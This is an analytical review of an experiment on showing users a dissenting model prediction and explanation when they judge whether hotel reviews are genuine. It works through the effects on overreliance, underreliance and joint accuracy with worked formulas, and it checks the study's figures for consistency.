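# Does showing users dissenting predictions alongside explanations preserve decision accuracy?

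## Dissenting predictions, explanations and joint accuracy

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model supplies a prediction and a person makes the final decision. Many systems also explain the prediction so that the person can judge whether to trust it. Some researchers have proposed adding a second prediction that contradicts the first, with its own explanation. Experiments can test whether people still decide as well with this addition, but the answer depends a good deal on the baseline used for comparison.

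*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) reports an experiment in which users had to decide whether a hotel review was written by a real guest or by a crowd worker who had seen only the hotel's name and website. One review was of the Hotel Allegro in Chicago. The reviewer, in town for an industry event, praises the staff but complains of a room a third of the normal size, an old-hotel smell under the paint and peeling baseboards. In the kind of display used in the experiment, the user sees one model's prediction that the review is real, with the words that support it in orange. Another model's prediction that the review is deceptive appears below, with its supporting words in blue.

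The *reference model* is the model whose prediction the user must accept or reject. The *dissenting prediction* contradicts that prediction on the same case, and the *dissenting explanation*, here the blue words, accompanies the dissenting prediction. The dissenting prediction need not be correct, or even likely to be correct.

### Explanations as arguments

The coloured words are a *feature attribution*, an explanation that marks the parts of the input that weighed most in a prediction. A common way to produce one is to fit a much simpler model, a weighted sum of the words, that imitates the complicated model on texts similar to the review, and then highlight the words with the largest weights. The weights can be positive or negative, so there will often be words for and against a single model's prediction, and a designer who highlights only the supporting words shows users one side of the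 evidence. Because the weights describe the model rather than the hotel, a word can weigh heavily towards "real" even when the model is wrong about the review.

A single explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies with 1,626 people who judged beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This improved their accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw the prediction and a confidence score, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation of the predicted label.

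In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used hotel reviews from the same collection as the Allegro example. Highlighting even random words made people follow the model more often, though the real attributions had a larger effect (people followed 78.7% of predictions with real attributions and 73.4% with random words).

Recent experiments with explanations written in full sentences had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode barely changed (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The experimenters warn against interpreting this as better judgement of the advice. Participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also followed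 predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, although the effect seemed to weaken when the wording was extremely persuasive.

There are exceptions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve and found that explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and related it to the verdict did not make people accept more wrong advice than they did with no explanation. In both cases, users could check the explanation against a path through the maze or a passage in a source. They cannot do this with an adjective highlighted in orange in a hotel review. If dissent is useful anywhere, it should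 be useful on tasks like the hotel reviews, where users can weigh an explanation but cannot verify it.

Reingold and colleagues argue for showing dissent by comparing the user to a judge and an explanation to one side's argument. A judge who hears only one side may trust it more than it deserves, and they liken hearing both to procedural due process. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes much the same complaint, that current explanations amount to persuading people to accept a recommendation, but he draws a more radical conclusion. He would often drop the recommendation and offer evidence for and against each option, whereas Reingold and colleagues keep the recommendation and add an argument against it.

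The analogy with a trial fails in one way that affects accuracy. Every contested trial has defence counsel, so no sensible judge treats counsel's presence as a sign of innocence. But a user who reads that another model disagrees may well treat the disagreement itself as a sign that the reference model is unreliable on this case. That inference can be sound if dissent appears mostly on doubtful cases. If the designer has arranged for dissent on every case, its presence carries no information, and only the content of the two explanations can help.

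### Why dissent can do harm

Models that disagree are easy to find. *Model multiplicity* is the existence of several models with similar overall accuracy that disagree on individual cases. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the subject and traced it to developers' choices, such as how to filter the data, which architecture to use and which random seed to start from. Two such models can perform almost equally well overall, yet one may approve a loan applicant whom the other rejects. They often produce conflicting feature attributions too, so a second model can supply a second argument as well as a second label.

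But dissent from an equally accurate model is weak evidence that the reference prediction is wrong. When there are only two labels, as with real and deceptive reviews, exactly one model is right whenever two disagree. If both have the same overall accuracy, each must be right in exactly half of the disagreements, since otherwise one would be more accurate overall. If the reference model is more accurate, the dissent is wrong more often than it is right. Users therefore see dissent in many cases where the reference prediction was correct, and they will reject some of those correct predictions.

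In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people who always saw a second opinion next to the model's recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more correct ones. Frequent disagreement on tasks where the model was right was a likely reason the second opinions did not help more, according to the paper's exploratory analysis. Rejecting more correct recommendations need not cancel the benefit. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a display of evidence for and against each hypothesis and reported higher decision accuracy than with a recommendation, along with a small rise in the rejection of correct model output.

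### Counting the errors

An invented example shows how the gains and losses add up. A reference model is right on 15 of 20 reviews and wrong on 5. A user who sees each prediction with a single explanation follows 13 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones.

*Overreliance* is the share of cases with a wrong reference prediction in which the user's decision matches it: here 4 of 5, or 80%. *Underreliance* is the share of cases with a correct reference prediction in which the user's decision departs from it: 2 of 15, or about 13%. With two labels, a user who departs from a wrong prediction lands on the right answer, so this user has 13 + 1 = 14 correct decisions. *Joint accuracy*, the share of final human decisions that are correct when the human has seen the model's output, is 14 of 20, or 70%. (With more than two labels the sum changes, because someone can reject a wrong answer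 and then choose another wrong one.)

Now the same user sees a dissenting prediction and explanation on every review, and follows 11 of the correct reference predictions and 2 of the wrong ones. Overreliance falls from 80% to 40%, while underreliance rises from 13% to 27%. The user makes 11 + 3 = 14 correct decisions. Joint accuracy is still 70% because the user makes two more correct decisions when the reference prediction is wrong, but two fewer when it is correct.

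The *break-even ratio* is how many points underreliance can rise, for each point overreliance falls, before joint accuracy drops. In this example it is one third, because the reference model is right three times as often as it is wrong, so a point of underreliance affects three times as many reviews as a point of overreliance. When the model is mostly right, a smaller rise in underreliance can therefore cancel out the benefit of a large fall in overreliance, or even reduce joint accuracy.

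Equal accuracy can also hide a change in how the user decides. *Discrimination* is the user's ability to follow correct predictions more often than wrong ones, as distinct from a general readiness to follow. With one explanation, the user followed 87% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones, and so barely discriminated between them. With dissent, the figures were 73% and 40%. The user discriminated better but was also less willing to follow a model that is usually right, and the effects of these two changes on accuracy cancelled out. If dissent had only made the user warier, lowering both rates by 40 points, the user would have followed 7 correct predictions and 2 wrong ones, and made only 10 correct decisions out of 20.

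Many researchers think the real goal is for users to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to do this and to act on the difference. They also find no consensus on how to measure it. One difficulty with the plain counts above is that a user can match a wrong prediction without relying on it, if they would have made the same mistake unaided. More refined measures are designed to separate reliance from this kind of agreement.

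### Three meanings of "preserved"

Accuracy is preserved only relative to some baseline. Suppose people judging the same 20 reviews without a model get 12 right.

| Who decides, and with what | Correct out of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 12 | 60% |
| Person with the reference prediction and one explanation | 14 | 70% |
| Person with the dissenting prediction and explanation added | 14 | 70% |
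| Reference model alone | 15 | 75% |

Accuracy with dissent shown was the same as with the prediction plus one explanation, ten points higher than for the person alone, and five points lower than for the model alone. All three comparisons cover the same 14 decisions, and reporting only one could mislead readers.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A team that already shows people a prediction with an explanation, and is considering adding a dissenting prediction, needs a comparison with its current display. An organisation whose staff work unaided will want to know whether they would do better with the prediction, explanation and dissent together. Comparison with the model alone shows any accuracy lost by keeping a person in charge. There can be good legal or ethical reasons to accept that loss, as Lai and Tan argue for deception detection, but its size is still worth knowing.

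The gaps between these baselines can be far larger than in the invented example. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people working alone were right on 51.1% of the hotel reviews. Their accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the predicted label and to 72.5% when they saw the label with highlighted words. The model alone scored 87%. A dissent display could therefore lower accuracy by ten points compared with the label and highlights, yet still leave people about eleven points more accurate than with no help, so whether it "preserved" accuracy would depend on the baseline.

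Research on human-AI teams in general shows the same split, with apparent success or failure depending on the baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, found human augmentation on average, meaning that the person with the AI beat the person alone. It did not find human-AI synergy, in which the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. An update restricted to generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, pools 1,955 effect sizes and puts the advantage over people alone at 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 effect sizes that also allow a comparison with the AI alone, the combinations trail the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this smaller set may differ from the rest in other ways, and neither figure isolates the effect of dissent.

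A claim that accuracy is preserved needs to specify how much loss is acceptable, as well as a baseline. The invented counts were exactly equal, which is rare in real experiments. The *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss of accuracy, fixed before the study, that would still count as preserving accuracy. With a margin of three percentage points, a true fall from 70% to 68% would be acceptable, but a fall from 70% to 66% would not. Showing that any loss is smaller than the margin is a stricter requirement than failing to find a statistically significant drop, since a small study can easily miss a drop that matters.

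In a 2024 conference paper, Reingold and colleagues claim that adding a dissenting prediction and its explanation to a reference prediction and a single explanation reduces overreliance without reducing joint accuracy.

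## The hotel-review experiment behind the claim

Reingold and colleagues hypothesized that people would agree with a wrong prediction more often if it came with an explanation. They also expected dissent to reduce overreliance "without significantly decreasing human accuracy". Under that wording, the second hypothesis can succeed even if accuracy drops, as long as the statistical test doesn't detect the drop.

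The researchers preregistered the study, filing a plan before they collected the data. They presented the study at a workshop in July 2023 and at AAAI, a large annual AI conference, in 2024. Both papers cover the same 178 participants, although the workshop paper calls the work a pilot study. The conference paper shows each group's results mostly in charts, but the workshop paper gives several of the averages as numbers, which are important to the claim about accuracy.

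### Choosing a task

The experiment concerns situations in which the model is usually more accurate than the person who decides. Reingold and colleagues set four requirements for a suitable task:

1. People had to be less accurate than the model.
2. The model had to make some mistakes, so that another model could disagree with it.
3. Every case needed an objectively correct label.
4. People had to be able to understand the explanations without special expertise, but the explanations could not prove the answer.

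Reingold and colleagues settled on hotel reviews because most tasks from earlier experiments failed at least one of these criteria. In an appendix, they reject the product reviews and law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used, because the model did not outperform people on them. Income and loan default have no objectively correct prediction, since two people with the same recorded characteristics can have different outcomes. Judging the risk of low blood oxygen takes medical knowledge. A path through a maze proves that the answer is right, and models rarely disagree about mazes. One task that used ingredient lists as explanations seemed suitable, but it was unclear what a disagreement between models would look like.

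Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) created the original collection for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They asked crowd workers to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake review from a happy guest, and paid them a dollar per review. They took the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, keeping only five-star reviews and excluding those by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake. The "deceptive" labels are therefore certain, but the "genuine" labels depend on how well this filtering worked. The original collection had 800 reviews, all positive. Reingold, Shen and Talati used an enlarged version with 1,600 reviews, which also includes complaints such as the one about the Hotel Allegro.

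People find it hard to tell real reviews from deceptive ones. When Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 reviews, the students got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. All three tended to believe what they read, and one labelled fewer than 12% of the reviews deceptive. Someone with this tendency will often agree with the model when it wrongly predicts "real", even without relying on it.

### Models, reviews and displays

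The reference model was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights for a review and predicts "real" or "deceptive" from the total. The model was 87% accurate. The dissenting predictions came from a three-layer neural network that used the same word data and was 79% accurate. Reingold and colleagues produced the highlights by running LIME, a common feature-attribution tool, and taking the 15 words that weighed most in each prediction.

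Reingold and colleagues also checked whether the highlights were faithful to the reference model. For about 3% of the 320 test reviews, the weights of the top 15 words added up to the wrong side of the decision threshold, and only one of those reviews appeared in the experiment. The top words overlapped by 56% with the words the reference model weighted most heavily. They ran these checks only on the reference model because, they reasoned, poor reference explanations could lower trust and exaggerate the effect of dissent. No comparable check shows how faithful the dissenting explanations were.

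The two models disagreed on 32 reviews in the test set, or 10%. The experiment used 20 of these: 12 on which the reference model was right and 8 on which the network was right. Every participant judged the same 20 reviews and saw the same reference predictions. The dissent group therefore saw a real disagreement between trained models on every review. On ordinary reviews, the two models would disagree one time in ten, and the reference model would be right 87% of the time rather than 60%, as in the experiment.

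Reingold and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

- Prediction only: the reference prediction, with no explanation.
- One explanation: the reference prediction with its supporting words highlighted.
- Dissent: the same display with the dissenting prediction and explanation below it, as in the Allegro example.
- Two-sided explanation: the reference prediction with the words for and against it in different colours, all from the reference model.

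The participants were fluent English speakers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. They received training for the display they would see, tips for spotting deceptive reviews and a warning that the predictions were not always correct. The task took about 15 minutes and paid $3.50, plus a dollar for getting more than half the answers right. (Someone who accepted every reference prediction would have scored 12 out of 20 and earned the bonus.) Reingold and colleagues excluded people who failed more than one of three attention checks, which left about 45 in each condition. They chose this size after a pilot with 20 people per condition suggested that 40 would be enough for a significant result on their hypothesis.

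### Results

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions (p = 0.850), but overreliance did (p = 0.007). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the conditions had no effect, so the accuracy result is not evidence of an effect.

In the main comparison, people followed an average of 60.6% of the wrong predictions with one explanation and 49.1% with dissent, according to the workshop paper by Reingold and colleagues. That is about one fewer wrong prediction per person, out of eight. The p-value for this difference is 0.001 in the workshop paper and below 0.001 in the conference paper, both from a test for a difference only in the expected direction. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the value, but it would still be small, so the fall in overreliance is solid for these reviews.

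Accuracy was 59.3% with one explanation and 57.6% with dissent. Reingold and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.210) as support for their hypothesis. But the estimated loss of 1.7 percentage points has a standard error of about two points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of several points.

Dissent also led to less overreliance than the two-sided explanation, with which people followed 59.5% of the wrong predictions (p = 0.009). This comparison is probably the most informative in the experiment, because the main result could otherwise be explained by people becoming more careful when they have more to read. The two-sided explanation also gave people more to read, by adding the reference model's words against the prediction, but they followed about as many wrong predictions as people who saw only the supporting words.

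The experiment did not support the hypothesis that one explanation makes people agree more with wrong predictions. The conference paper states the comparison backwards, saying that overreliance was not greater with the prediction alone than with one explanation. The workshop version by Reingold and colleagues states more clearly that adding an explanation did not significantly raise either overreliance or agreement with the wrong predictions. The argument for dissent starts from the premise that a single explanation is persuasive, but this experiment did not demonstrate that.

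Participants also rated how much they trusted the model's suggestions, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". Average trust was lowest in the dissent condition. Many people in that group wrote that they distrusted the suggestions. A few said they had followed whichever paragraph had more highlighting, which suggests that at least some people compared the amount of highlighting instead of checking the explanations against the review.

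### Did people discriminate better?

Reingold and colleagues argue that dissent did more than make people disagree with the model, because accuracy would have dropped if the fall in agreement had only produced underreliance. That would be true if people had disagreed more only with correct predictions, but the fall in overreliance shows that they also disagreed more with wrong ones. A more likely possibility is that dissent made people warier of all predictions, whether right or wrong. Their argument doesn't exclude this, but the workshop averages can be used to check it.

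People shown one explanation got 59.3% of the 20 reviews right, or 11.9 on average. They rejected 39.4% of the 8 wrong predictions, which gave them 3.2 correct answers. The other 8.7 must have come from the 12 correct predictions, so they followed 73% of those. The same calculation for the dissent group gives 7.4 of the 12 correct predictions, or 62%.

| Condition | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Gap | Joint accuracy |
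|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One explanation | 73% | 61% | 12 points | 59.3% |
| Dissent | 62% | 49% | 13 points | 57.6% |

The two groups were almost equally good at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. People who saw dissent followed fewer wrong predictions, which cut overreliance by 11.5 points, but they also followed fewer correct ones, which raised underreliance by 10.5 points. Because the predictions were wrong for 8 of the 20 reviews and correct for 12, underreliance could rise by only two thirds as much as overreliance fell, or about 7.7 points, before accuracy dropped.

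If dissent had simply made people 11 percentage points less likely to follow any prediction, without improving their judgement, they would have lost about 1.3 correct answers on the 12 reviews where the model was right and gained about 0.9 on the 8 where it was wrong. Accuracy would have fallen by about two points. The observed fall was 1.7 points, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference between the two. A general loss of trust would therefore have produced much the same results that Reingold and colleagues interpret as a sign that dissent may help people calibrate their trust.

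These figures don't rule out an effect of dissent on discrimination, because the rates for correct predictions are reconstructed from rounded averages and the gap of 12 or 13 points in each group is uncertain by several points. But the experiment gives no positive evidence that discrimination improved, and the stable accuracy doesn't show that it did.

### People who never saw the model

After the main study, Reingold and colleagues gave the same 20 reviews to 45 more people, who worked without a model and were 61% accurate. The reference model was 60% accurate on these reviews. No assisted group differed significantly in accuracy from the people who worked alone (p-values between 0.15 and 0.45).

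Adding dissent did not measurably reduce accuracy compared with showing one explanation, but the prediction and explanation had not improved accuracy either. People and the model were about equally accurate on these reviews, so people could agree with the model much more or much less often and still be right about 60% of the time. The 20 reviews therefore do not meet the requirement that people be less accurate than the model. The hotel-review task as a whole does, but selecting reviews on which the two models disagreed removed the reference model's advantage.

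Agreement with the model did change. Reingold and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. People who worked alone had a kappa of 0.115 with predictions they never saw, presumably because people and models respond to some of the same signs of a fake review. People shown one explanation had a kappa of 0.34, a highly significant difference. People shown dissent agreed with the model about as much as those who worked alone.

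The dissent group also answered much like the unaided group on individual reviews. The two groups differed significantly on only one of the 20, which is about what chance would produce. This comparison is fairly weak because, with 45 people in each group, the share choosing a given answer would have to differ by around 20 percentage points to be significant. The unaided group also took part later, so random assignment does not guarantee that it resembled the other groups.

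The unaided group's accuracy and kappa allow a rough estimate of how often they would have matched the reference model's correct and wrong predictions. If the model labelled about half of the 20 reviews real and half deceptive, people working alone matched about 64% of its correct predictions and 43% of its wrong ones. Showing one explanation raised these figures to 73% and 61%, and adding dissent lowered them to 62% and 49%. On this estimate, dissent removed most of the model's influence when it was wrong and all of its influence when it was right.

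Reingold and colleagues interpret the similarity favourably. In their view, people who saw dissent learned not to rely too much on the model and followed their own intuition more. One participant in the dissent group described consulting the AI briefly and then going "with my own determination more based on the details given". That may well be what happened, and it does no harm when people's own judgement is as good as the model's. But the experiment was supposed to represent situations in which the model is better, where people who decide much as they would have alone lose most of the model's benefit.

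### Two inconsistencies in the reported figures

Reingold and colleagues write that people working alone reach "at most 62%" on this task, citing Lai and Tan. In their appendix, they cite the same source for both 51.1% and around 62%. Lai and Tan's figure for people working alone is 51.1%, and the 61.9% they report is for people who saw the predicted label. The best of the three students Ott and colleagues tested also happened to score 61.9%, which would fit the phrase "at most" and may be where the number came from.

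The confusion matters because the unaided group in Reingold and colleagues' study was 61% accurate, about ten points higher than Lai and Tan's unaided group, yet Reingold and colleagues say their result agrees with the earlier work. Part of the difference could come from the choice of reviews, the people recruited, or the tips for spotting deceptive reviews, if the unaided group received them too. Whatever the reason, anyone planning a similar experiment should measure unaided accuracy on the exact cases they will use, as Reingold and colleagues eventually did, instead of borrowing a figure for the whole collection.

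The number of disagreements also conflicts with the other figures. If the reference model was 87% accurate and the network 79%, the network made about 26 more mistakes on the 320 test reviews. The two models disagreed on 32 reviews, so the reference model must have been right on about 29 of those and the network on about 3. But the experiment used 8 reviews on which only the network was right, and there could be no more than 5 even if both accuracies were rounded in the most favourable direction.

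At least one of the figures must be wrong, or they describe different models or data. Later in the same paper, Reingold and colleagues train simpler networks on the same reviews. These networks are about 89% accurate and get right about 40% of the 38 reviews that the reference model gets wrong, or around 15, which is more than enough to supply the 8. The network behind the experiment may have been more accurate than reported, but this is a guess.

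Everyone judged the same reviews, so the inconsistency does not affect the comparison between the groups, but it does affect how far the results apply to ordinary use of these two models. If the network was 79% accurate, its dissent would be right in only about one disagreement in ten. The dissent participants saw was right on 8 of the 20 reviews, so they had much more reason to take it seriously than a user of the two models would.

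### Limits of the design

No group saw a dissenting prediction without an explanation. People in the dissent condition read that another model predicted the opposite and also saw the words it highlighted, so the experiment cannot show which of these reduced overreliance. The opposing prediction alone could have been enough. This matters to anyone deciding whether to build dissenting explanations, because a second prediction is much easier to produce and quicker to read without an explanation.

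The two-sided condition only partly fills this gap. It shows that opposing words from the reference model are not enough, but the dissent display differed from it by introducing another model and a contradictory prediction, and by highlighting words chosen by the network. In the workshop paper, Reingold and colleagues acknowledge that further studies are needed to tell whether the result comes from the choice of words or from the way the display frames them. One way to find out would be to show people the reference model's own opposing words under the heading "another model", though this would deceive them.

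Reingold and colleagues also limit their hypotheses to this one task, noting that the effects of explanations vary widely between tasks. In the workshop paper, they leave the question of where dissent helps most to future work. They also suggest trying counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change in a case for the model to change its prediction. A reader can at least check whether such an explanation is plausible, which is hard to do with a set of highlighted words.

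The most important limitation appears in the appendix, where Reingold and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on a different task, with more readable explanations and a model that is more accurate than people on the cases shown. That experiment would properly test the claim about accuracy, because following the model less could then make people's decisions less accurate.

A repeat would also need more reviews. This experiment used the same eight reviews to measure everyone's overreliance, so adding participants would make the average for those eight more precise but wouldn't show what would happen on others. If the highlights on two or three of them looked especially odd, or the network's words especially convincing, those few reviews could account for much of the difference.

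## Calculating what dissent can cost or gain

In the hotel-review experiment, the changes in reliance lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The same changes would have lowered it by 7.6 points if the reference model had been right on 87% of the reviews instead of 60%. Anyone planning or judging a study of dissent can calculate such effects with a few formulas.

### From reliance to accuracy

Let a be the reference model's accuracy on the cases used. When there are two labels, a user can reach a correct decision by following a correct prediction or by overriding a wrong one, so:

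joint accuracy = a × (follow rate when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (override rate when it is wrong)

The follow rate in this formula is one minus underreliance, and the override rate is one minus overreliance. The same formula in terms of errors is:

joint accuracy = 1 − a × underreliance − (1 − a) × overreliance

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right on 75% of the cars. People who saw the plainest display followed 67.8% of the correct predictions and overrode 43.8% of the wrong ones, so their joint accuracy was 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8%, or 61.8%. With the most detailed display, people followed 77.4% of the correct predictions and overrode 35.4% of the wrong ones, which gives 66.9%. Accuracy was five points higher with the detailed display even though people caught fewer of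 the model's mistakes.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build a formal analysis on this identity but define two of the terms differently. They call a user over-reliant if the share of predictions the user follows is higher than the model's accuracy, and under-reliant if it is lower. Nobody can be both under their definition, whereas most people show some of each under the definitions used here.

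The overall follow rate says little about accuracy by itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow 66.7% of its predictions. They could be 100% accurate if they override only the wrong predictions, or 33.3% accurate if they override only correct ones. (The paper also gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for users who follow 90% of the predictions, but this is a slip. Someone who overrides 3 of 30 predictions, 20 of which are correct, gets between 17 and 23 right, or 56.7% to 76.7%.)

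Many papers report only the model's accuracy, the overall follow rate and joint accuracy. These three totals are enough to recover both of the rates in the identity, because:

share of all cases in which the user follows a correct prediction = (joint accuracy + overall follow rate + a − 1) / 2

Schoeffer and colleagues do the equivalent calculation for a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan. The model was 67.4% accurate, people with static explanations followed 85.9% of its predictions, and their joint accuracy was 61.5%. They must therefore have followed a correct prediction in 57.4% of all cases and a wrong one in 28.5%. That is 85% of the correct predictions and 87% of the wrong ones, so they were no more likely to follow a correct prediction than a wrong one.

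Schoeffer and colleagues also propose scoring the quality of reliance from 0, for the worst accuracy possible at a given follow rate, to 1, for the best. This score is a poor way to evaluate dissent, because it changes with the follow rate even when people choose at random which predictions to follow. With a model that is right 70% of the time, they would score 0.3 if they followed 70% of its predictions and 0.5 if they followed 50%. So a display that only made people follow fewer predictions would appear to have improved their reliance.

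### The break-even ratio

A fall in overreliance raises joint accuracy by the size of the fall times (1 − a). A rise in underreliance lowers it by the size of the rise times a. The two effects cancel out when the rise in underreliance divided by the fall in overreliance equals the break-even ratio, (1 − a)/a.

| Accuracy of the reference model | Break-even ratio | Rise in underreliance that cancels a 10-point fall in overreliance | Change in joint accuracy if people follow all predictions 10 points less often |
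|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.67 | 6.7 points | −2.0 points |
| 75% | 0.33 | 3.3 points | −5.0 points |
| 87% | 0.15 | 1.5 points | −7.4 points |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 points | −9.0 points |

When a model is more accurate, dissent can prevent fewer mistakes and can lead people to reject more correct predictions. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and users follow 60% of its wrong predictions. Even if dissent eliminated overreliance, accuracy would improve by only 3 points, and a rise in underreliance of slightly more than 3 points would cancel that gain.

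The last column of the table assumes that dissent lowers both follow rates by the same amount. Schoeffer and colleagues show that for users who cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones at all, expected accuracy is (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × the follow rate. Each one-point drop in the follow rate therefore lowers expected accuracy by 2a − 1 points. The same is true for users who can tell the difference, if both follow rates fall equally.

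In experiments, overreliance and underreliance often move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI acting as devil's advocate reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with second opinions, without a significant change in accuracy. To tell whether accuracy will suffer, an evaluator needs to compare the sizes of the two changes, not just their directions, with the break-even ratio.

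In the hotel-review experiment, underreliance rose by 0.91 points for each point by which overreliance fell, which is above the break-even ratio of 0.67. The used-car experiment had no dissenting model, but it shows how closely the two rates can move together. With the most detailed display, people followed 9.6 points more of the correct predictions and 8.4 points more of the wrong ones than with the plainest display. A display with the opposite effect would raise underreliance by 1.14 points for each point of overreliance removed, more than three times the break-even ratio for that model. If ratios near one are typical, dissent will reduce accuracy whenever the reference model is clearly more than 50% accurate on the cases shown.

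People are also certain to do worse than the model alone if they follow too few of its predictions. A model that is right on 90 of 100 cases makes 10 mistakes. If users override more than 20 predictions, at least 11 of those predictions were correct, so the overrides add more errors than they remove. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a model has accuracy a, people who follow less than 2a − 1 of its predictions cannot match that accuracy. This minimum is 20% for a model that is 60% accurate, 74% for one that is 87% accurate and 90% for one that is 95% accurate.

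### Going back to one's own judgment

People who lose confidence in a model may fall back on what they would have decided without it, in which case the two follow rates won't fall equally. Reingold and colleagues suggest that this happened in the hotel-review experiment. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) similarly models how people decide without assistance, then treats the AI's influence as a change to that process.

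A much simpler version is enough to estimate the cost of dissent. Suppose the user adopts the model's prediction on a share w of the cases and decides independently on the rest. If h is the accuracy of people working alone, then:

joint accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × h

The weight w measures the model's influence. When dissent reduces w, accuracy changes by the reduction times (h − a). Dissent therefore doesn't change accuracy if people are as accurate as the model, and it lowers accuracy more as the model's advantage grows.

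The averages from the hotel-review experiment correspond to a weight on the model's prediction of roughly 0.3 with one explanation and 0.1 with dissent. The model was 60% accurate on those reviews and unaided people were 61% accurate, so cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 raises joint accuracy by 0.2 points, from 60.7% to 60.9%. If the model had been 87% accurate and unaided people still 61%, the same cut would have lowered joint accuracy by 5.2 points, from 68.8% to 63.6%.

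A uniform fall in following has different effects from a cut in the weight people give the model. Suppose people working alone are right 61% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. Without seeing the model's predictions, they would match 61% of the correct ones and 39% of the wrong ones. Cutting the weight by 0.2 makes them follow correct predictions 7.8 points less often and wrong ones 12.2 points less often, because they already agreed with more of the correct ones. The table compares this with a uniform fall that produces the same total number of overrides.

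| How following falls | Model right on 60% of cases | Model right on 87% of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| People return to their own judgment | +0.2 points | −5.2 points |
| People follow all predictions less, by the same amount | −1.9 points | −6.2 points |

Which of these happens makes a large difference to accuracy with the weaker model, but with the stronger one, dissent lowers accuracy substantially either way. The hotel-review experiment was too small to distinguish between them.

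People who go back to relying on their own judgment can also seem to have become better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. In this example, the gap between the follow rates for correct and wrong predictions widens from 15 points to 20 when the weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The gap widens even though people are no better at judging the advice, because they rely more on their own judgment, which was already somewhat better than chance. An evaluator needs a comparison group working without the model to know whether dissent helped people assess the predictions.

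When the model is more accurate than the person, dissent improves accuracy only if people abandon the model's wrong predictions more readily than its correct ones. The formula can be extended to give wrong and correct predictions separate weights. If the model is right 87% of the time and people are right 61% of the time, the weight on wrong predictions would have to fall more than four times as far as the weight on correct ones. For example, if the weight on correct predictions fell by 0.05, the weight on wrong ones would have to fall by at least 0.21. Highlighted words that users cannot verify seem unlikely to produce such a large difference.

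### When dissent appears on only some cases

When there are only two labels, a dissenting prediction is right exactly when the reference model is wrong. The dissenting predictions that users see therefore have an accuracy of 1 − a, however accurate the second model is on other cases.

The value of a in all these formulas must therefore be the reference model's accuracy on the cases where dissent appears, which can be far below its overall accuracy. If dissent comes from disagreements between two models, this value is:

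a = 1/2 + (reference model's overall accuracy − second model's overall accuracy) / (2 × share of cases on which they disagree)

Suppose the reference model is 87% accurate, the second model is 84% accurate, and they disagree on 10% of cases. The reference model is right on only 65% of the disagreements, which raises the break-even ratio from 0.15 to 0.54. On the other 90% of cases, where the models agree, it is right about 89% of the time. Dissent that makes people rely less on the reference model therefore does less harm to accuracy if it is shown only when the models actually disagree.

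It also limits the total effect. If a share q of the cases carries dissent, the overall change in accuracy is:

q × (change on cases with dissent) + (1 − q) × (change on the other cases)

A loss of 5 points on 10% of cases lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points, provided that people treat the other cases as before. Two accurate models also cannot disagree often, because the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, as Reingold and colleagues note. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time therefore disagree on at most 10% of cases. This limit doesn't apply if a designer trains extra models to produce dissent on every case. Then a is the reference model's overall accuracy, and any loss applies to all the cases.

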